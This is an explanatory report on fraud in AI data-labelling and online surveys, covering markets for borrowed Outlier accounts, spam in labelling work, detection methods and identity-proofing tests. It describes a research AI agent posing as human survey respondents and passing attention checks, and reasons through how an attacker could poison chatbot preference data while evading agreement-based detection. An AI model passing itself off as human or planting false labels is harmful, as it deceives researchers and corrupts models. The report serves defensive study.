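Google's staff don't claim to have solved the problem. In late October, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) covered an interview in which Google's John Mueller advised website owners against low-effort tactics such as these lists because Google's systems would "eventually" catch up. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. A better test of the policy would be to repeat Germain's experiment with a few dozen invented contests, half on new websites and half on established ones, and count how many reach an AI Overview and how long they stay there.

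## Case reports of false accounts in data-labelling and survey work

Researchers who simulate fake participants don't have to pay for accounts, but anyone who wants to label data for a large AI company under another person's name has to get an account from someone. Journalists have found a busy market of people who claim to sell these accounts.

### The market for Outlier accounts

Outlier is a platform where people write prompts and rate chatbots' answers from home. It is part of Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Applicants supply a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Much of the application process is automatic because the company needs to hire quickly.

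Outlier's pay depends on the country where the worker signed up, so a mathematician in Nairobi can earn far more through an Italian account than at Kenyan rates. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation, found that some people get around the pay gap by buying an account. Others, known as taskers, work on the account of someone in a richer country and split the wages with the owner.

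The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number. Someone with a Kenyan number, calling himself Felix, asked for Bartolome's personal details so that he could open an Outlier account to use or perhaps sell. Felix began the application, and Outlier asked Bartolome to upload his photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they don't know whether the account would have passed. Felix claimed to set up ten accounts a day this way.

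Bartolome then tried to buy an account for $70 from "Rehan", who said it paid $35 an hour. Bartolome sent the $70, then another $30 when Rehan asked for more. Rehan then asked for a further $50, which Bartolome refused to pay, and Bartolome never received an account. If the account existed and paid what Rehan said, a buyer could have earned back the full $150 in less than five hours.

In another test, the reporters posed as "Tudor", an account owner looking for taskers, and offered them 40% of the earnings. At $35 an hour, the tasker would get $14 and Tudor would get $21 without doing any of the work. Six people from Kenya replied. One, Victor, called the offer "not bad" but said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another, Jonathan, sent dated images of projects he had worked on through an Italian account. A seller in India offered Tudor an Indian account for $25, but there was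 little demand for those because the pay is so low. Scale AI's other labelling platform, Remotasks, had a large operation in Kenya until it left in March 2024, which may explain why so many of the taskers were Kenyan.

The taskers' screenshots are moderate evidence that people work on borrowed accounts, though every screenshot came from someone who wanted Tudor to hire them. The adverts are much weaker evidence of how many accounts change hands, since some sellers, like Rehan, may have nothing to sell. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and had recently invested $14 billion in Scale AI, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider pointed them out.

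### Forty blocked accounts

Mugo, another Kenyan who contacted Tudor, said he managed a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He couldn't work out how the company was identifying them. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people.

If Mugo was telling the truth, Outlier's monitoring works at least some of the time, but one man had still got 40 accounts past the sign-up checks. Comparing applicants' faces to find duplicates might not have helped, because each account could have had a different real owner. The 40 accounts can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many others it missed.

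The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor "must pass identity verification before accessing work" and that it also monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. Monitoring after sign-up is more likely than verification to catch borrowed accounts, and may be what caught Mugo.

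### Spam in work for Google and OpenAI

A worker can also supply fabricated records without borrowing anyone's account. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* says the documents describe contributors flooding the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

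Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid and that some came back after Scale AI caught them. The work often called for an advanced degree, but a former manager who reviewed contributors' work said nobody verified degrees. The manager recalled Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once.

In memos, Scale AI called for refusing or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This is a crude way to reduce spam because it also shuts out honest workers. It probably also increases demand for borrowed accounts, since an honest labeller in a banned country can work only through someone else's.

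A Scale AI spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents could show both a serious spam problem and an effort to clean it up. They are good evidence that spam entered Scale AI's system, but they don't establish how much reached Google. Nobody has measured the spam's effect on a model.

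Similar reports about work for OpenAI appeared in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses. Several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Two of the three contractors who spoke to 404 Media said they knew of such dismissals, and one said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. An internal document indicates that a single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

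Catching these people is difficult. Scale AI had advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT text. The guidelines for the OpenAI work forbid such programs because they are unreliable. Reviewers must instead look for an overall pattern, such as repetitive wording or unusually fast work, and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. This may be better than relying on a bad detector, but reviewers can also mistake a person who writes quickly and repetitively for a machine. The reports give no figure for wrongful dismissals.

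An identity check would probably have passed the dismissed contractors, since they may well have used their real names. It would probably have excluded Jonathan, even though he may have solved the mathematical problems on his Italian account well.

### Cheating for wages and cheating for influence

The known motive in all these cases is pay. The sellers want a fee, the owners want a share of the wages, and the spammers want to finish more tasks in an hour. None of the reports describes anyone using an account to control what a model learns.

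The case reports do suggest that a deliberate attacker could get access fairly cheaply. In the earlier illustration, five dishonest labellers supplied 10% of the comparisons used to tune a chatbot, about the share that researchers have used to poison preference data. Five accounts would cost $750 at Rehan's final price of $150 each, which is far more than the $5 each assumed in earlier examples, but the attacker would also collect wages. The price would hardly deter anyone with a serious reason to influence a model, although a seller like Rehan might take the money and deliver nothing.

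An attacker would have less control over which model the work affected. Outlier does not name its clients, and a labeller can do only the tasks that the platform offers. Victor's Canadian account had no work in the week he spoke to Tudor, and the project on Jonathan's Italian account had been withdrawn. An attacker trying to plant false ratings in one company's model might buy several accounts and never get a task for that company.

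The spam cases may also make attackers seem easier to catch than they would be. Victor said Outlier suspends accounts for poor work. A spammer saves effort by doing every task badly, but an attacker who wants a few false labels accepted has good reason to do the rest carefully, and so would look like one of the platform's better workers.

### An AI agent that passed survey checks

Like data-labelling companies, survey companies have trouble verifying people they cannot see, and some recruit from the same pool of workers. AlgorithmWatch found Prolific accounts for sale; Prolific supplies both participants for academic surveys and labellers for AI data. Researchers have studied cheating in surveys much more openly than companies have studied it in labelling.

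In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it took on an invented person's age, income, education and home state, and gave answers consistent with them. For instance, an 88-year-old persona reported having children but spending no time at their sports matches, because the children had grown up.

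Survey researchers include attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to find people who aren't reading. Westwood tested an AI agent on 20 of these checks, 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also gave it tasks that an AI can do easily and most people can't, such as writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of the time, as a person would.

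A single added instruction to favour one party changed the fake respondent's answers about politics but not the party it claimed to support. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

However, the attacker would need accounts, and the polling company would have to select them. Suppose a company has 100,000 members and invites 1,500 at random. Only 1.5% of the fake accounts would receive an invitation, so the attacker would need about 670 accounts to supply 10 answers and about 3,500 to supply 52. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle and thinks the most exposed polls are those that accept anyone who clicks a link. Polls that choose people from a list of home addresses are probably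 immune.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour for months. They also object that Westwood withheld the AI agent's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still a good one, because showing that an AI can pass a survey's questions, as Westwood did, does not show that AI agents have filled survey panels.

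### How many respondents look like AI

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked directly for AI agents by giving the same survey to 211 people in person and to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms. They chose five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. The most effective test checked how respondents typed, including whether their typing was unusually fast or even. They counted anyone who failed at least one test as a possible AI.

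| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's service using Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The in-person group makes these figures useful because it shows how often real people fail the tests. Several other tests flagged many supposed AIs, but more than 16% of real people failed them too. With samples this small, Prolific's 6.0% is not significantly different from the in-person rate. Even the 41.0% may include people who looked up answers or pasted text, since nobody was watching them.

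The tests also caught every agent that ran on its own using an expanded version of Westwood's prompt. They missed a third of the responses from one commercial agent when a person helped it. An expert who knew all five tests in advance built an agent that was never caught, although it did not attempt one of them for legal reasons. This agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would run such an agent to make money, but an attacker could have other motives. Using the agent to submit 52 answers and reverse a poll would cost about $324, which is trivial for a political campaign or a foreign government. Obtaining thousands of accounts would be much harder, and the researchers say that the enrolment procedures on the platforms with low failure rates seem to prevent people from launching many agents at once.

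The platforms' responses to Westwood's paper are harder to assess. Verasight published *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* in November 2025. Later, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents failed a test, a significantly higher rate than among people tested in person, which suggests that the problem had not been solved. Amazon Mechanical Turk, long a popular source of cheap survey answers and labels, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues do not give a reason.

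Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", but participants who fit that description may still submit answers they didn't write. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had an innocent reason, but others were probably putting the question to a chatbot. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers.

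Surveys open to the public have even less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that was promoted partly on social media. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week, the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A jump that large is easy to notice, but 30 false responses would have nearly doubled the honest total without looking strange.

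### Questions with known answers

A company that buys labels often has no direct contact with the people who produce them, so it has to judge the labels themselves. One simple method is to mix in questions whose answers the company already knows.

Suppose a worker compares 200 pairs of chatbot answers. The buyer already knows the better answer in 20 of the pairs and rejects anyone who gets fewer than 16 of those right. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing, but the buyer will also reject about one in 23 honest workers who are right 90% of the time.

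Hidden questions with known answers work well for catching people who guess. However, a skilled impostor on a borrowed account would pass as often as an honest worker. An attacker who judges everything fairly except answers about one company would also pass as often, unless some of the hidden questions happen to be about that company. A chatbot might pass too, if the questions are easy enough. The method is harder to use for matters of taste, where experts may disagree about the right answer.

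### Agreement between labellers

If there are no known answers, the buyer can give each question to several people and compare their answers. The simplest score is a worker's average rate of agreement with each of the other workers, counting only the questions both answered.

Cheating workers can outscore honest ones when each worker is scored by average agreement with the others. In a hypothetical group of five workers, three are honest and two copy from the same chatbot. Any two honest workers agree on 70% of questions, an honest worker and a copier agree on 65%, and the two copiers agree on 95%. Each honest worker therefore scores 67.5%, while each copier scores 72.5%. A buyer who dismissed the workers with the lowest scores would dismiss the honest ones.

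Dawid and Skene published a more elaborate method in 1979 that estimates the correct answers and every worker's error rates together. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, uses them to estimate how reliable each worker is, then revises the answers by giving reliable workers more weight, repeating these steps until the estimates stop changing. This is better than counting agreements when workers make independent mistakes, but two people who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes and can look reliable.

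The skilled impostor passes here as well. Good judgements agree with other people's good judgements, whoever owns the account.

### Agreement beyond what a chatbot would say

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to deal with copying, based on the peer prediction described earlier. The buyer first has a chatbot answer the same questions, then measures how much the workers agree beyond what the chatbot's answers can explain.

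Ana and Ben honestly label ten online comments that the buyer's chatbot has already labelled toxic. They agree that five are toxic and three are harmless, but each calls a different one of the remaining two toxic. They therefore agree on 80% of the comments. The buyer also compares Ana's answer on each comment with Ben's answer on a randomly chosen one. Since each of them calls six comments toxic, those answers will match 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Ana's score is the difference between the two rates, 0.28.

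Cal copies from a similar chatbot and labels all ten comments toxic. He agrees with Ben on 60% of them, but he also matches Ben's answer on a random comment 60% of the time, so his score is zero. A second copier wouldn't help him, because the two would agree on every comment and every random pairing. The full method repeats this for the comments that the chatbot called harmless and combines the results.

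The researchers tested it by replacing some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied from GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

| What people labelled | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene | Zhang, Pang and colleagues |
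|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The improvement was largest for people's preferences between chatbot answers, data that developers use to tune their models. The older methods could also fail badly on this data. In the worst tenth of trials, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.41 or less, worse than chance, while the equivalent figure for the new method was 0.77. These results may be slightly pessimistic, because the researchers counted all the original workers as honest and some may have cheated.

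In these tests, however, the buyer used the same model as the copiers. When the researchers compared labels from different models, the buyer's model often failed to account for much of the agreement between a copier and an honest worker. A buyer who doesn't know which model the copiers used could therefore miss some of them. Older methods often did better when all the cheaters were guessing or repeating the common label.

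Zhang, Pang and colleagues also limit their claim to simple cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and fills in the rest without looking. The claim does not cover workers who work out the honest answer and then decide whether to report it. They say catching such workers may require checking many answers against the truth.

A deliberate attacker would be this kind of cheater. If Ana gave the opposite of her honest answer on a random 5% of comments, her expected score would fall only from 0.28 to about 0.25. Such a small drop would not stand out, because some honest workers in the real data scored lower than the average cheater. An impostor who did the work well would see no drop in score.

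Asking several people the same question can still limit the damage, even if it doesn't reveal who is lying. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of a buyer's labelling accounts. If one randomly chosen worker judges each comparison, the attacker decides 10% of them. If three workers judge each one and the majority wins, the buyer pays three times as much, but the attacker can be sure of the result only when at least two of the three accounts are theirs, which happens 2.8% of the time. With 30% of the accounts, the attacker would control the majority on 21.6% of comparisons, so paying for extra labels protects the buyer much less if accounts are easy to get.

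## Tests of identity checks on people who supply data

Many data-labelling platforms try to keep attackers from getting accounts through identity proofing, usually by asking each applicant for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Independent tests show that identity-proofing products vary greatly in how many fakes they accept and how many honest people they reject.

### From a name to a live face

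NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out how US federal agencies, and the companies that check identities for them, should do this. For somebody applying from home, the process usually goes as follows:

1. The company collects the applicant's name, date of birth, address and a government number, such as a Social Security number. Together these should single out one person.
2. The applicant photographs an identity document. The company checks that it is genuine and compares the details with official or other credible records.
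3. Software compares the photo on the document with a selfie.
4. Software tests whether the selfie came from a live person in front of the camera, which is known as liveness detection.

The first step proves little by itself, because anyone can type in a name. It does let the company look for an existing account with the same details, which helps show whether each person is counted only once. A genuine document shows that the named person exists, and the face match and liveness test are meant to show that the applicant is that person. To find out whether someone has already enrolled under another name, the company would have to compare each new face with every face it has on file, which NIST allows but does not require. No step examines the records the person will later supply, so the process can't show whether those records are unaltered or true.

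NIST defines three levels of identity checks. The lowest is meant to stop automated sign-ups and synthetic identities. The next requires more evidence, to stop simple forgeries and the use of stolen documents, and the highest requires an on-site session with trained staff. A private data-labelling company can choose to do less than the lowest level requires.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also limit how often each check may go wrong:

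| Check | Fakes or impostors accepted | Genuine applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Face match | 0.01% or less | 1% or less |
| Liveness | Under 7% | No limit given |

A company could meet the document and face-match limits and still turn away almost 11% of honest applicants before it tested for liveness. The loose limit on documents matters most when the applicant's identity is invented. A forger who puts their own photograph on a false card can pass the face match and the liveness test, because the face is theirs and they are in front of the camera. Only the document check and the comparison with outside records can catch them.

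If a company compares each new face with all the others, NIST allows one false match per 1,000 searches. A platform with 900,000 workers could therefore wrongly match up to 900 honest people if it searched for each of them once. NIST requires staff to review every match before the company refuses anyone, since two applicants who look the same may be twins.

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed past it

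In a presentation attack, somebody holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask in front of the camera, while a biometric injection attack bypasses the camera. NIST warns that every kind of remote proofing, including video calls with trained staff, is vulnerable to injection in some way.

Software checks for presentation attacks by looking for signs that the camera is pointing at an object instead of a face. Passive products do this from an ordinary selfie, while active products also ask the user to blink or move their head. These tests also give some protection against injection, since the injected video has to look live, but NIST says they are not enough to stop every injection attack.

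Detecting injection also means checking where the image came from. NIST requires companies to look for virtual cameras, phone emulators, and jailbroken or rooted phones, and to examine the image for signs of manipulation. On video calls, staff must ask the person to perform random actions, such as moving an object between the camera and their face, which may expose a fake.

Searching an image for traces of forgery is likely to become less effective over time. Companies must test this method against the forgeries available to them and record how many it misses, but a new image generator may not leave the same traces. A check on the camera should stay effective for longer because it doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is. However, it may also flag people who modify their phones for innocent reasons.

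The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), defines the attack, describes how detection systems and other precautions can reduce the risk, and explains how to draw up a test plan. A laboratory must also test whether the product accepts genuine users, because otherwise a product could score perfectly by rejecting everyone. The specification excludes presentation attacks, which have their own standard, so a buyer who wants protection against both needs the results of two sets of tests. For identity documents, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of ways to detect forgeries, similarly found no single framework that evaluates both physical fakes and digital forgeries.

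The international successor to the European specification, ISO/IEC 25456 (*Biometric data injection attack detection*), is still a working draft. It builds on the European text and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the testing company iBeta already offers tests against the European specification and expects the international standard in 2027.

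The trade press also repeats an industry forecast that injection attacks will total more than 4 billion by 2028. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of an attack, because a program that submits the same fake video a thousand times could count as one attack or a thousand. Companies that sell detection software benefit from the larger number.

### Error rates in independent tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs some of the few public tests of these products, at a facility in Maryland. For its 2025 document test, it collected identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied by a federal investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected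 too many genuine documents. Only one system met the standard for both kinds of error, and Microblink says it was the company's own.

DHS held similar tests of face matching and liveness detection. The table shows some of the results, including several that vendors published about their own products:

| System | Genuine applicants rejected | Fakes or impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
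| Documents, system 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Documents, system 4 | Over 97% | Over 10% |
| Face match, Paravision | Under 0.08% | Under 0.01% |
| Passive liveness, Paravision | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Active liveness, Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Active liveness, system 2 | About 6% | 0% |

Document system 5 rejected few genuine documents, but it accepted about one in seven fakes. System 4 rejected nearly all the genuine documents and still accepted a tenth of the fakes. If half of its applicants had used fakes, more than three quarters of the documents it accepted would have been fake. System 4 may have been badly configured, but a company that never tested it with genuine documents might have mistaken its high rejection rate for good security.

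NIST's 10% limit for documents came from an earlier round of DHS tests. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* says those results depended on which state had issued the document and which phone took the picture. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted the figure. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that DHS withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, although DHS official Arun Vemury called the error rates "quite large". The limit may therefore reflect the error rates products could achieve more than how many forgeries an agency can tolerate.

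Face matching works much better. The DHS RIVR test included 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 met all the minimum standards, but three rejected more than half of genuine users.

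The error rates also depend on who the impostor is. When DHS paired people with impostors of similar demographics, the median system's false-match rate rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it acceptable. One vendor, Shufti, says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. That is one in 5,000, twice the rate NIST allows for face matching in general. This harder test is closer to what a platform faces, because someone using another person's passport has good reason to choose one whose owner looks like them.

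Liveness detection's results fell between those of the other two checks. Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the standard for accepting genuine users but only one met the standard for rejecting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The vendors may have tuned their products to avoid annoying customers. The test used presentation attacks, so its results can't be used to estimate how many injected videos a product would stop.

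### The same face in a darker room

People who label data from home may take their identity-check selfies in dim light. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They photographed 634 paid volunteers with three kinds of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive liveness systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. Everyone in the pictures was genuine, so every rejection was a mistake.

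Seven of the nine systems kept false rejections below 3% on all three phones in office lighting with staff helping the volunteers. Four did so when the volunteers followed on-screen instructions to take their own pictures, and only one did in near darkness. One system rejected no genuine users in office lighting, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of those using an iPhone and 4% of those using a Samsung. Howard and colleagues estimate that a system with a typical false-rejection rate of 1.4% in office lighting would reject 2.8% of people taking their own pictures and 5.4% in low light.

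These errors come from a single step. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) worked with the US General Services Administration to test the whole process. They had 3,991 people photograph their identity cards and faces on their own phones for five commercial products. Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. The true failure rate may be higher, because these figures leave out people who gave up partway through, some for technical reasons.

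One product rejected Black participants, and people with darker skin, more often than chance could easily explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely. Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if every group's rejection rate falls within a margin of error, but the margins are wide, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The best product had an average rejection rate of 10.5%, and a group with a rate of 15%, which is 43% worse, would still have fallen within its margin. NIST's rule for face matching is stricter and allows no group to do more than 25% worse than the whole population.

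Neither study tested fakes, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean that a product was any better at keeping impostors out.

### When a person's records are too new

Lenders can also catch an invented person by checking how far back the person's records go, how many kinds of record there are, and whether they agree. Somebody who claims to be 50 should have decades of addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts, but a synthetic identity often has a history that began two years ago. The Federal Reserve's made-up applicant Joe Smith looked suspicious partly for this reason.

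NIST recommends that companies check how long an applicant's phone or email account has existed, whether the phone number has recently moved to another device, and whether the postal address is a rented mailbox. It also recommends looking for many applications from the same device in a short time. The only such check it requires is a search of death records, which can catch people using a dead person's details.

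Each of these clues also applies to some honest people. An 18-year-old has no credit history, and a recent immigrant may have a new phone number, a new bank account and no earlier address that a local lender can confirm. Survivors of identity theft may have contradictory records, and homeless people may have no address. A detector that looks for new, thin or inconsistent records will flag many of these people.

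When synthetic identities are rare, a larger share of the applications a detector flags are honest. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from synthetic identities, and its detector catches 95% of the synthetic ones but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 95 synthetic applications and 495 honest ones, so about five in six flagged applications are honest.

Those mistakes would not be spread evenly. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 honest applicants are young or have recently arrived, and the detector flags 30% of them but only 2.5% of everybody else. The total is still 495 false alarms, but 270 of them come from a group that makes up 9% of the honest applicants. All the figures in this example are illustrative. If a platform rejected everyone the detector flagged, its workers would become noticeably older and more settled. If those workers judge chatbots' answers,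 the answers would come to reflect a narrower set of people.

Companies must give people a way to contest a decision, and NIST recommends offering those who fail an automated fraud check a trusted referee, a trained person who can weigh other evidence. At ten minutes each, the 590 flagged applicants would take about 98 hours to review. A bank may be willing to spend ten minutes on a mortgage customer, but that is harder to justify for someone who might label data for an afternoon.

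Labelling platforms also recruit worldwide, and an American credit bureau is unlikely to have records on a mathematician in Nairobi. To use this method fairly, a platform would need good records from every country where it hires. Otherwise, it would have trouble telling real foreign applicants from invented ones.

### Checking the same worker again

None of this catches borrowed accounts, because their owners are real people. AlgorithmWatch found people offering such accounts for labelling work, and the price of these accounts limits what a stricter document check can achieve. Suppose a forged document costs $15, and a forger can keep trying until one is accepted. With document system 5, which accepted 13.8% of fakes, a successful forgery would cost about $109 on average. With Microblink's system, which accepted 0.88%, it would cost about $1,700. But if a borrowed account costs $150, the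 last price a seller quoted the reporters, an attacker facing Microblink's system would borrow an account instead.

A platform can instead repeat the face check after sign-up. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for one of its platforms says the company may collect selfies and images of identity documents when people join and "at regular intervals thereafter". Someone other than the account's owner cannot pass these later checks without the owner's help.

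Many owners take a share of the wages, so they have a reason to help. The check therefore works mainly by making the arrangement inconvenient, and surprise checks are more inconvenient than scheduled ones. An owner who can respond in time to four out of five surprise checks has about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. However, a passed check shows only that the owner was present for the selfie, and someone else may have done the work before and after it.

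Repeating the check also gives honest workers more chances to fail it. At the 2.8% error rate that Howard and colleagues estimated for people taking their own pictures, about a quarter of honest workers would fail at least one of ten checks. Letting them try again would almost eliminate the problem if the errors were random, but a worker who failed because of a dark room and an unsuitable phone will probably fail again under the same conditions.

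Repeated checks may be most useful for workers with a large influence, such as those who write or compare answers for tuning a chatbot, and when something changes, such as a login from a new country. There appear to be no published figures for how many borrowed accounts any labelling platform has caught this way.

### The complaints against Scale AI

These checks reduce workers' privacy. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, alleging that Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports.

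Outlier's workers must send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company called Persona. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the group alleges that these checks are invasive, that Outlier repeats them without explanation, and that they violate the EU's rules on biometric data. It also alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor workers, some of them recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research group DiPLab found that it could turn the resulting file of recorded activity into a video replay of a whole work session.

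Scale AI calls the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. In a statement to The Register, reported in Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, it says that contributors know about its practices and consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people correctly. Noyb replies, in effect, that the system is disproportionate to those aims. Clubic adds that Persona may also collect a person's location and credit data.

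The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so consent is a weak defence if workers have to agree in order to be paid. Noyb says that Outlier "forces workers to go through an invasive biometric verification to earn money". Scale AI's stronger argument is that borrowed accounts are a real problem and that one check at sign-up cannot find them. To settle this, a regulator would need to know how many fraudulent accounts the repeated checks catch and whether a less intrusive method would catch as many.

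It would help to judge each kind of monitoring separately. Noyb says that Outlier loads trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and it is hard to see how these would help find a borrowed account. Recording keystrokes has a better justification. In the survey research described earlier, typing patterns were the most effective sign that an AI agent was answering, and a sudden change in them might also reveal a new person at the keyboard. But keystrokes are also among the most intrusive things a platform can record.

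Volny's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) reports that terms Outlier published in August 2026 allow it to take a screenshot of a worker's screen about once a minute, but only during work sessions on certain projects. Outlier warns that the screenshots may show private messages. Volny also notes that sending data to an advertising company does not prove that anyone used it for targeted advertising, a question the authorities have yet to examine. No regulator has ruled on the allegations in the complaints.

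Identity data is a risk for as long as a company holds it. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, or longer if the law requires it. In 2026, a breach at Mercor, another company that recruits people to train AI models, reportedly exposed workers' identity documents and biometric data. Workers can't replace biometric data as they would a stolen password. Stolen documents and videos may also help somebody impersonate the workers elsewhere, adding to the fraud that identity checks are supposed to prevent.

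### Proving personhood without a name

Some services need to know only that each account belongs to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way to show this without revealing who the person is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then gives them a digital credential to keep on their phone. When they sign up for a website, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, without identifying which one.

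The website also receives a pseudonym that is the same each time that person uses the site but different on every other site. The site can therefore refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. Websites cannot compare pseudonyms to find shared users, and the issuer does not learn where people use their credentials.

This would suit a site such as Chatbot Arena. The attacker in the earlier example, who needed 25 accounts to cast 500 votes, would have to get 25 people to help. It would be less useful for paid labelling, because the platform has to know who its workers are to pay them and report their taxes.

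The most obvious objection is that people could rent out their credentials. If they charged $5 each, the attacker could still buy those 500 votes for $125. Defenders can reply that this is far more than 25 email addresses cost, and that an owner whose credential gets banned loses their own access to the site. But the privacy protection limits that penalty because it hides the ban from other sites, where the owner can still rent out the same credential. Making credentials expire would force renters to go back to the owner, but would also inconvenience honest users.

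A credential also excludes people who can't get one. Someone without a birth certificate may fail the issuer's check as they would any other identity check, and a person who fears the government may not want to apply. Adler and colleagues suggest that different institutions could issue credentials, which need not depend on biometrics. This would help, but it makes it harder to hold each person to one account. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers that do not compare their lists, one person may be able to open five accounts, though that is still much better than having no limit.

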